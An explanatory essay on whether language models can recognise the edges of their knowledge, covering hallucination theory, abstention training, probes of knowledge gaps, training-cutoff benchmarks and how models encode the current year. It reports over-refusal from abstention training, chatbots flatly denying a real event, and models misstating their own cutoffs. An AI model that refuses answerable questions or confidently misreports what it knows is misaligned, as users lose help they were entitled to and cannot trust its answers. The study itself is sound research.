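# Can language models learn where their knowledge ends?

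## What a knowledge gap is, and what knowing about one requires

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and anything it can state about the world without looking it up has to come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A knowledge gap is something true that a model cannot state from its weights. Gaps arise because the training text stops at some date and covers many subjects thinly, and because developers sometimes alter a finished model so that it loses a fact or gives a different one. Researchers want to know whether anything inside a model indicates such gaps, and whether the model can report them honestly instead of inventing an answer or denying that anything is missing.

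On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several AI chatbots about it. ChatGPT flatly denied it, replying, "That didn't happen." The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and said the claim was likely misinformation. Anthropic's Claude and Google's chatbot avoided the mistake, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

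Two days later, CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. They blame inconsistent decisions about when to search, which seems a fair diagnosis of the product but doesn't explain the model's own part in the error. A model whose data ends in September 2024 has no evidence either way about January 2026, so without a search the accurate reply is that it cannot tell.

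Newer models have since replaced the versions in that test. OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The episode illustrates a kind of failure but does not measure how current assistants perform.

### Why training leaves gaps unmarked

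Pretraining, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. After enough training, "Ulaanbaatar" becomes the most likely continuation of "The capital of Mongolia is". The model stores this fact as a tendency to continue certain text in a certain way. A database can have an empty row where a fact is missing, but the model has no such marker for a fact it never learned.

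The training text also doesn't include a list of what is missing from it. People write down birthdays they know, but nobody publishes a list of the birthdays missing from a particular training set. Wrong answers are rarely marked as wrong, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists this shortage of marked errors as one cause of invented answers.

What the model does learn is the form of an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained model must make such errors. Divide all plausible strings into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and let $\mathrm{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an error.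 Then use the same model as a classifier: call a string valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and try that rule on a half-and-half mixture of valid text and randomly drawn errors. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of strings the rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta ,$$

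where $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that threshold and should be small after ordinary pretraining. For a birthday that never occurred in the data, nothing separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The classifier then does little better than a coin flip, and the bound pushes the error rate towards one.

The earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) linked the error rate to how often facts appear in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala found no comparable statistical pressure toward errors on facts that appear more often. A model could avoid this minimum error rate by answering "I don't know" to every question, but it would then fail at predicting text, which is the purpose of pretraining.

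So models mostly have to learn to admit ignorance in later training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training on example prompts paired with the responses they want. Kalai and colleagues argue that the later stages often encourage guessing instead, because most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. To counter this, developers train for abstention, which means declining to answer because the knowledge is missing. A common recipe, used in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), starts by testing the model on a set of questions. The training set then keeps the answers to questions the model got right and uses a stock "I don't know" as the desired response to the rest. This can cause over-refusal, in which the model abstains on questions it could have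 answered. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists over-refusal and continued hallucination as the two ways such training goes wrong.

Abstention differs from a safety refusal, where a model declines a request because it is harmful, but the two may share internal mechanisms. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares cases where a model abstains because a question is unclear, because it lacks the knowledge to answer, or because the request is harmful, and finds that the patterns of internal activity behind them partly overlap.

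### Four ways to lack a fact

The Maduro case is a gap of time because the event happened after the training data ended. Gaps that exist because a fact is rare are probably far more common. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open models about each one eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They labelled a fact unknown when fewer than a quarter of the valid answers were correct. By that standard, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Although Wikipedia is routinely included in training data, the unknown share was at least 58% for every model even among the tenth of facts with the most popular subjects.

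Such a test measures the knowledge a model shows when asked. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from the knowledge its weights contain. A fact might be in the weights and still not appear in the model's answers. This seems to explain few of the failures here, since for 91–98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight attempts produced the correct answer. The knowledge boundary is the line between what a given model can and cannot answer correctly from its weights, and in practice people always draw it by asking the model questions.

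Developers create the remaining gaps on purpose. If a private citizen complains that a model gives out her home address, the developer can train the model further until it no longer does. Removing a fact this way is called unlearning. An engineer can also replace a true fact with a false one, for example by editing a model's weights so that it says the Danube flows into the Baltic instead of the Black Sea. This kind of gap looks harder to detect, because the model still has a fluent answer and the question may seem entirely familiar.

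### Registering a gap, acting on it, reporting it

"Knowing that you don't know" involves more than one ability, and a model can have one without another. One is having an internal state that differs when knowledge is missing. Researchers look for this state with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal activations. Aijaz and colleagues trained probes on activations recorded after the model had processed a question but before it had written anything. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the probe reached an AUC of 0.953, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen known fact above a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing would give 0.5. Classifiers given only the question's length or its subject's popularity reached at most 0.60, so the probe detected more than those surface features.

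The same model replied with some form of "I don't know" to 51.5% of the Arabic questions whose answers it lacked, but to only 5.0% of the English ones. The English rate was this low even though a simple classifier can detect an internal difference between questions the model can answer and those it can't.

For a model to know about a gap, its behaviour must also depend on the internal state that marks the gap. A probe cannot establish this, because it may pick up information that the rest of the network ignores. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models. It compared two of the model's scores just before the first word of a reply: the score for the most likely token that would begin an answer, and the score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The difference between them separated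 answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance (a mean AUC of 0.811), but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

They then fitted adjustable gates to the models' components to find which ones drive the decision to answer or abstain. Components that push towards an answer tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push towards abstention come later and are often too weak to reverse it. A small classifier reading those components decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, so the components held usable information that the model did not use. Nguyen and colleagues call this "a failure of control rather than of knowledge". But their benchmarks consist of questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting passage is missing or inadequate, so the same account may not hold for facts that a particular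 model never learned.

A model can also say where its knowledge ends without having the internal state. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a developer posting as dmarkin reported on OpenAI's forum that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as the end of its knowledge and declined to state later facts reliably. The model was repeating a line from its system prompt, the hidden text that a provider places before the conversation. OpenAI's documentation gives 31 August 2025, and another user was getting news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. If the system prompt had contained the right date, the model's statement would have been true, but the model would still have been repeating the prompt. A correct statement about a boundary is therefore weak evidence that the model has any access to that boundary.

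### One missing answer and the general boundary

The GPT-5.4 case concerns a general boundary, the month in which the data ends. Recognising that one particular answer is missing is a separate ability, and a model can have either one without the other. Developers can write down the general boundary for the model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a prompt that gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of reliable knowledge and instructs the model neither to confirm nor to deny later claims it cannot check. A model that follows this instruction would avoid a denial of the Maduro kind, whatever its internal state, but the date would not help it recognise that it doesn't know an obscure fact from 1950.

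A model's training cutoff can even mislead about which recent facts it knows. Claude Opus 4.6 had training data up to August 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and Donald Trump took office as president in January 2025. Anthropic still stated in the model's system prompt that he was president. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that the model would otherwise have denied it, misled in part by its older knowledge of his false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the sentence for the next model, whose data ran to January 2026. If Willison is right, a model reasoning from its cutoff alone would have concluded that it knew who was president, yet answered incorrectly.

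### Questions nobody can answer

Much of the early work on this subject tested something easier. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into five groups: matters without scientific consensus ("Are we alone in the universe"), speculation about the future, personal preference, sums with too many unknowns, and philosophy. A program counted a reply as uncertain if it closely resembled a stock sentence expressing uncertainty. GPT-4, the best model tested, scored 75.47% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed unanswerable questions and needless doubt about answerable ones. Two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

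A reader can sort most of these questions correctly from their wording, without knowing anything about the model. The question about Kalai's birthday is different because Kalai can answer it and DeepSeek-V3 could not. Abstaining is the right response only because of a fact about DeepSeek-V3's weights. SelfAware's scoring even penalizes models for admitting this kind of ignorance. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, and if it had admitted ignorance on the rest, the metric would have counted each admission as an error.

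### Boundary or list?

Abstention training might teach a model to use whatever internal difference separates what it knows from what it doesn't. Its abstention should then extend to new topics and change when its knowledge changes. Or the training might teach it only which questions to refuse, based on their topic, phrasing or inclusion of an obscure name. The training examples are compatible with either outcome because they pair questions with refusals without including the reason for refusing.

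Sceptics can point to earlier findings, cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), that abstention learned through instruction tuning struggles to carry over to other domains and model settings, and that fine-tuning can erode it. However, *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training a model on a maths problem about a payphone, with one necessary sentence left out, made it abstain more often on other unanswerable problems. Training on the same problem with the sentence restored left abstention near its starting level, although the vocabulary was otherwise identical. This difference is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a list of topics. Still, a missing premise can be detected from the prompt alone, unlike a fact missing from the model's weights.

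A memorised list could also pass for self-knowledge. Aijaz and colleagues found that models from different families lack largely the same facts. Of the facts one model lacked, 76–99% were also unknown to another, partly because unknown facts were so common. A model that had only learned which questions language models tend to be unable to answer would therefore be right about itself most of the time. The known facts overlapped much less between families, so better tests of self-knowledge are questions that one model can answer and another cannot, and questions whose answers a model has since gained or lost.

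## Where a model's knowledge stops in time

A newer model can answer many questions that an older one cannot, because its training data covers later events. For example, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and Claude Haiku 5.5 a year later, so the newer model should know about events in early 2026 that the older one could not have seen. To test self-knowledge with such questions, a researcher has to know when each model's knowledge ends, and three dates could serve. The declared cutoff is the date when the developer says the training data ends. The effective cutoff is the date after which a model's measured knowledge falls off, which can differ by topic and source. The self-reported cutoff is the date a model gives when asked. These dates often differ by months, and sometimes by years.

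### What developers declare

Some developers now give two cutoff dates for each model instead of one. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a training data cutoff, which covers the full range of the data, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The second date is earlier than the first or the same. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dates were July 2025 and February 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they were January 2026 and August 2025, and for Claude Opus 4.7 both were January 2026. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, about a model released in September 2026, also lists both dates, and both are June 2026.

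A user looking for a single date can still easily pick the wrong one. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives both dates in its specifications, but its comparison table shows only February 2025, under the heading "knowledge cutoff". Anthropic wrote on a help page that Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025, which is the reliable-knowledge date on the model page. For Haiku 4.5, the same help page gave July 2025, which is the training-data date.

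Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may be limited to January 2025, fourteen months earlier. The warning does not list the domains.

### Matching a model to old copies of Wikipedia

The idea of an effective cutoff comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who wanted to estimate it without seeing a model's training data. They relied on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

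$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A model usually has low perplexity on text that closely resembles something in its training data. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected the version of each that was online each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Because the topics are the same every month, changes in the average mostly reflect how well the model fits each month's version of the articles.

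The method gives the right answer in a case where the answer is known. Three families of models learned only from the Pile, an open dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. All three fit the Wikipedia of March 2020 best. The RedPajama models, however, fit the Wikipedia of mid-2019 best, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data and found two causes. First, new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Most developers use Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes its pages in periodic batches, and a 2023 batch includes many copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood years earlier. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Second, developers run software to delete repeated documents, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing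 or citation numbers, so many copies of an outdated version can remain while the official recent copy appears once.

Comparing two versions of the Pythia models supports this account. One was trained on the Pile as published, the other on a deduplicated Pile without the two extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The second version lacked the first's sharp minimum at March 2020 and fit an earlier date, because deduplication had removed the deliberate copies that outweighed older, accidental repeats.

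The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which developers of closed models rarely provide. It also measures only which version of a document a model predicts best, and a model could predict the 2019 version of Wikipedia best while answering many questions about 2022 correctly. Researchers still use the method as a reference. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the year implied by a model's verb tenses with the method's estimates, using existing estimates for eight models and rerunning the method on five more.

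### Asking dated questions

Testing with questions avoids both problems. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3 drafted some 8,400 questions from them, and the researchers selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They wanted questions whose answers nobody could have worked out in advance, such as "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?", rather than questions about predictable facts such as the date of Cinco de Mayo.

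Every model received the same prompt, which called for a short answer without speculation and invited the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then scored each reply for faithfulness to the reference answer: 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap and 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83).

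Placed in order of event date, a model's scores form a long series $y_1,\dots,y_n$. An algorithm called PELT looks for the points where the average level shifts. It chooses the number of breaks $m$ and their positions $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$ to minimise

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} C\big(y_{\tau_j+1},\dots,y_{\tau_{j+1}}\big)+\beta m ,\qquad \tau_0=0,\ \tau_{m+1}=n .$$

Here $C$ measures how poorly a single level describes the scores in one segment, and $\beta$ is a fixed penalty for each break. The algorithm keeps a break only if splitting the series there improves the fit by more than the penalty. The researchers do not set the number of breaks in advance, so the algorithm can return one sharp edge, several steps or no breaks.

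| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected breaks | Self-reported cutoff | Abstention, segment by segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | Nov 2023 | 6.5% at first, 77.0% at the end |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | Apr 2024 | 28.7%, 46.8%, 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 | Sep 2021 | 5.9%, 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Jan 2024 | Nov 2023 | 0.4%, 12.6% |

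xAI's Grok-4 comes closest to the popular idea of a cutoff. Its average score stayed near 1.7 out of 2 from 2021 until late 2024, then dropped in two quick steps at the date xAI gives for the end of its training data. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost most of its score ten months before its declared cutoff. But it averaged only 0.72 even in its better period, so a modest decrease in data could have been enough to bring it to its lowest level early.

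Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. The second drop is close to the model's declared cutoff, which Pęzik and colleagues cite as January 2025 and Anthropic gave as March 2025 on its Transparency Hub. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop could mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, which Anthropic then supplemented with more selective data.

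Their own results make that explanation less convincing. Twelve of the 35 models they tested have their first break in February 2023, and those twelve come from nine different companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. A shared cause seems more plausible, either sparser web text from around then or harder benchmark questions. Grok-4's scores don't drop then, so the questions were at least answerable. The 2023 drop in Sonnet 4's scores is probably real, but only weak evidence about how Anthropic trained it.

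### How steep the edge is

A break is by construction a sudden change, so PELT will describe a gradual decline as one step or several. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, fitted a shape that allows for a slope. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese about the Chinese market and half in English about the American one. Typical questions ask for an inflation figure or for the day on which a share index hit its low. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. For each model they fitted the monthly accuracy with

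$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}(t)=a_{\mathrm{lo}}+(a_{\mathrm{hi}}-a_{\mathrm{lo}})\left[\frac{B-t}{B-S}\right]_0^1 ,$$

where the bracket stays between 0 and 1. Accuracy holds at $a_{\mathrm{hi}}$ until month $S$, declines in a straight line, and reaches $a_{\mathrm{lo}}$ at month $B$.

They also checked whether later questions are simply harder. Four older Qwen2.5 models, released before any of the months in that comparison, answered the same questions. Their accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points between the first four months and the last four. Over the same kind of window, accuracy fell by 50 points for GPT-6 Astra and 10 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so question difficulty explains little of GPT-6 Astra's decline but a good part of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

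The length of the decline varies a lot between models. Claude Haiku 5.5 began to decline in October 2025 and reached its low level eight months later, in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took seven months, and the Chinese open model Qwen3.8-27B took three. Haiku 4.5 dropped sharply, from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February, but neither the date nor the steepness of its decline is well established. When Li and colleagues redrew the questions at random a thousand times and repeated the whole procedure, the date for Haiku 4.5 ranged from July 2024 to April 2025.

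Even so, that range ends before July 2025, when Haiku 4.5's training data ends. The best estimate, February 2025, is the date Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge. The data from the last few months before the training cutoff apparently had almost no detectable effect on the model's answers to these questions.

### Why the last months are thin

People continue to write about an event long after it happens. A by-election produces news stories that week, then analyses, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions for years. Suppose people publish text about an event at a rate $r(u)$ when $u$ months have passed. If the training data ends at month $C$, the amount of text it contains about an event in month $t$ is

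$$N(t)=\int_0^{\,C-t} r(u)\,du ,$$

which shrinks to nothing as $t$ approaches $C$. The newest events are therefore the ones that the data mentions least, often only once, and facts that appear once are the ones Kalai and Vempala showed a pretrained model must often get wrong. The old pages in new web archives, which Cheng and colleagues documented, tilt the balance further towards the past. Anthropic describes the result in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which learned from data up to July 2025 but whose knowledge is most reliable up to January.

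On this account, models should know widely repeated facts up to a later date than other facts, and the results by topic fit that. Haiku 5.5's knowledge of how whole markets moved reached its low level in March 2026, its knowledge of particular industries in June, and its knowledge of economic indicators and policy, which every outlet repeats, in August. August was the latest month the method could return, and it falls after the end of Haiku 5.5's declared training data, so the exact month should not be taken literally. Economic news also had the latest well-located date, or tied for it, in the other models where Li and colleagues could compare topics.

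Even two declared dates may not be enough to show where a model's knowledge ends. Haiku 5.5's official dates are both June 2026, but its accuracy on these questions declines from October 2025 onward.

### Knowledge beyond the declared date

An early fall-off is a nuisance for ordinary users, but researchers who test whether models can predict the future worry more about the opposite error, where a model knows about events after its declared cutoff. These researchers often use backtesting, which means asking a model with a declared cutoff of, say, October 2023 to forecast events from 2024 whose outcomes they already know. If the model saw some of those outcomes in training, it can recall them and appear to be a good forecaster.

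Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call declared cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee". Developers publish them to warn users about stale answers, so they have a reason to name an early date and little reason to rule out later data. The date may also cover only pretraining, while the human feedback used afterwards was collected later and can contain newer information. Their example is a version of GPT-4o with a declared cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Biden had met Xi in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues note that this is only suggestive, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

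FinCutBench provides firmer evidence. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, but Astra's accuracy did not reach its low level until June, and 97% of the random redraws gave the same month. OpenAI's separate summary of Astra's training content explains the difference, since it discloses that some of the data was collected as late as 6 August. GPT-5.6 Sol has an even larger apparent gap, from February to June, but June was the latest month the method could return for Sol, and the American questions alone gave March.

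Li and colleagues also tested the effect on a realistic task by asking Sol to recall the earnings per share that large American companies had reported for particular quarters. Sol's answers were within the permitted margin 87% of the time for results published before its accuracy began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after the low point. An older model's score on the same questions fell from 13% to 4%. A researcher who trusted the February date and backtested Sol on results from March or April could partly be testing its memory. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer of a few months after the declared date. The only strict limit on the model's knowledge is its release date, and even that doesn't hold if the developer later adds news to the system prompt.

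### What the models themselves report

Self-reported cutoffs are the least accurate of the three dates. Grok-4's was about a year too early (November 2023 in Pęzik and colleagues' text, October 2023 in their summary table). GPT-OSS-120B's was two years too early by the benchmark's estimate and almost three by OpenAI's.

The wrong dates may come from ChatGPT. GPT-OSS-120B gives September 2021, the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenChat 3.5, an open model from a different developer, gives the same month. Four models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI give October 2023, the declared cutoff of GPT-4o. The web has many ChatGPT transcripts in which the assistant states its cutoff, and models may simply be completing a familiar sentence. The Llama 3 models do give the date that Meta declares, December 2023, but on the benchmark their knowledge fell off in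 September or earlier.

Grok-4 gave its cutoff as a date in 2023, but it answered questions about most of 2024 well and began to write "I don't know" in large numbers only on questions about events around the end of that year. If it had been comparing each question with its stated cutoff, it would have begun abstaining on questions about events roughly a year earlier. Its abstentions are therefore largely independent of the date it reports and follow its real knowledge much more closely.

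That falls well short of showing that the models recognise their own boundary. The prompt told them not to speculate and supplied the words for abstaining, so the rates measure how they behave when asked to be careful, and most users never ask for that. Comparing abstention before and after a break is also somewhat circular, because PELT puts the break where scores fall, and a reply of "I don't know" lowers the score by not matching the reference answer. If a developer trained a model to decline questions about 2025, the benchmark would find a break there even if the weights held the answers. This is a real possibility, since when Li and colleagues allowed "I don't know" as an option, Astra chose it for 96.4% of questions about 2026, although it got 53.8% right when it had to pick an answer.

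In the smaller models, abstention can be only loosely related to missing knowledge. Gemma 3 4B, from Google, averaged only 0.36 out of 2 before its break, so it already lacked most of the answers, but it abstained on just 0.4% of the questions. After the break, its average fell to 0.14 and its abstention rate rose to 12.6%. If Gemma abstained because it lacked the answer, it should have abstained often before the break too. It seems to respond to something that marks a question as recent, perhaps a year in the wording ("early on December 4, 2024") or a name that was not in its training data. GPT-OSS-120B abstained more often, on about a third of the later questions, but it attempted the rest, and its average score for the whole later period was 0.19.

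## How a model encodes the current date

Grok-4 gave a cutoff in 2023, but its abstentions matched the actual end of its knowledge, about a year later. This could happen if training leaves a model with more than one representation of the date, so that the year it states when asked is separate from whatever affects how it handles recent events. Researchers at Stanford tested for this separation in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, using two tasks that each yield a year. If a model had a single representation of the current year, the two answers would agree, and changing one would change the other.

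### The year in the verbs

People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2040 there will be", and a model that predicts text has to learn the difference. The associative task gives a model the words "In [year] there" and records the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for both ("In 2025 there is an election scheduled"). The associative current year (ACY) is the earliest year for which the past verbs are less likely than the others:

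$$\mathrm{ACY}=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future})\,\}.$$

Suppose a model gives the past verbs a total probability of 0.61 and the other verbs 0.32 after "In 2021 there", and the totals are 0.44 and 0.49 after "In 2022 there". If the past verbs are also more likely for every earlier year, the model's associative current year is 2022. Neither prompt is a question about the date, so the model can't respond with a stock sentence about its cutoff.

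The researchers tried this on 13 base models, which have only been pretrained. The associative year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method, which finds the old version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. For example, the training data of Llama 3.1 8B ends in December 2023. Its verbs switch at 2022, but the version of Wikipedia it predicts best is from May 2019.

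That comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method. On the five models trained on the Pile, the two methods do about equally well, with average errors of five and six months. The gap comes from the eight newer models, where the perplexity method may be correctly identifying an old version of Wikipedia rather than misjudging the end of the data. Scoring in whole years also favors the verb-tense method, since a model whose data ended in September 2020 gets an error of zero for answering 2020. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but OLMo2-7B then didn't switch tense until January 2029, five years too late.

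The switch also appeared with six other templates, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", so it doesn't depend on one exact wording. Another check put the verb before the year, as in "The party was fun in 2019" and "The party is fun in 2019". The probability of both sentences rose as the year approached the end of the training data and then dropped sharply. The drop also marks where the data ends, but because it occurs in both tenses, it probably reflects how rarely the training text mentions later years more than any choice of tense.

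Verb counts in the training data explain much of the result. OLMo2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The models were pretrained first on a large general collection of web text, then on a smaller, more selective one. The researchers sampled the data from each stage and counted how often each verb followed the exact words "In [year] there". The counts alone gave a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. OLMo2-1B switched verbs at 2021 after the first stage and at 2023 after the second, while OLMo2-7B switched at 2022 and 2024.

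Counting past-tense and future-tense sentences may also explain why the associative year was too early for eight of the 13 models. Data that ends in 2023 contains few past-tense sentences about 2022, but it includes the future-tense ones written before that year. For years near the end of the data, predictions can therefore outnumber accounts of what happened.

### Facts give an earlier year, or none

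The verbs change with the year written in the prompt. The researchers also tried to recover the year from the models' knowledge of events, but got no clear answer. They wrote 29 prompts that named an event without its date, from "During the FIFA World Cup in South Africa, there" (2010) to "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there" (2028). If the OLMo2 models had connected each event with its date, present and future verbs should have become more likely for events around and after 2023, but they didn't. Past verbs dominated even for events that hadn't happened yet, and more strongly after SFT.

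Another test had models name the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Winter Olympics. The answer "PyeongChang" implies a year between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave an answer that was right for 2023 on only 4% of prompts. On 81% they gave an answer that was right for an earlier year, on the other 15% they gave one that had never been right, and they never declined to answer. After SFT, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions, and the answers they gave were closer to the cutoff.

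In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) had already measured this lag on a larger scale. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared a model's replies with the correct answers for each year. Llama 2's replies best matched the answers for 2019, although its pretraining data ends in September 2022.

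They then tried to move it forward by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version on questions paired with their 2022 answers. Its score on the 2022 answers, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. Neither the fine-tuning examples nor the test questions mentioned a year. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the fine-tuning examples, so the model could hardly have learned the answers during fine-tuning. It must have already had many of the newer facts but favoured older ones. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five worked examples, did almost as well (27.4).

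One version learned to name the year its answer came from before giving the answer, so that it could use an older fact when it lacked the 2022 one. It scored a bit lower on the 2022 answers (25.7), but its answers were more often right for at least one year. This is an early example of training a model to report a limit that varies by question.

Zhao and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as adjusting the model's internal sense of time. That claim may be too strong, because they measured only which answers the model picked. The Stanford experiments show that one measure of a model's date can move by decades while another stays the same.

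### How a year selects a tense

To see how OLMo2-7B uses a year to determine a verb's tense, the Stanford researchers intervened while the model ran. The model passes each token through 32 layers, and each layer produces an activation for that token, which is a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers looked for a single direction, in effect one weighted sum of those numbers, that determines the tense.

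The test runs the model on "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there", then runs the first prompt again with its value along the chosen direction replaced by the value from the 2040 run. Everything else stays the same. If the direction carries the relevant information, the next word should change from "was" to "will". An algorithm adjusted the direction on 20,480 pairs of prompts, and the researchers tested the result on 1,024 others.

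They found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A randomly chosen direction produced the expected tense for only 14% of pairs, the share where both years call for the same tense and the swap should change nothing. The search also failed completely on a copy of the model with random weights, so the algorithm alone wasn't creating the effect.

Other swaps help show what the direction represents. Swapping in the value from a number in a sum, such as 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", worked more than 90% of the time in five early layers, but the rate had fallen to 35% by layer 22. Apparently, the early layers treat any number that looks like a year the same way, and later layers respond more specifically to dates. Swapping in phrases such as "In summary" mostly failed.

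This is stronger evidence than a probe alone would provide, because changing the direction changes what the model writes. It shows that the model links a year in the prompt to a tense. The model doesn't need to store "it is 2023" anywhere to do this, because the present is just the point along the line of years where the tense changes.

### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when someone asks what year it is. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", took the model's most likely answer to each, and rounded the average to a whole year. They gave base models sentences to complete instead, such as "Today, the year is".

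At the end of pretraining, before SFT, the answers were scattered. OLMo2-1B's averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and the model gave its answer an average probability of only 6.1%. OLMo2-7B's averaged 2016. Neither average matches 2023, when the data ends, or 2010, the most common year in the final stage of pretraining. This isn't very surprising, since the right continuation of "Today, the year is" depends on when someone wrote it.

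After SFT, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, and the average probability rose to 60.0% for the smaller model and 52.5% for the larger one. Later training barely changed the answer. Because 2023 was also the most common year in the SFT data, SFT might have taught the models to answer the question consistently, or it might have supplied the year.

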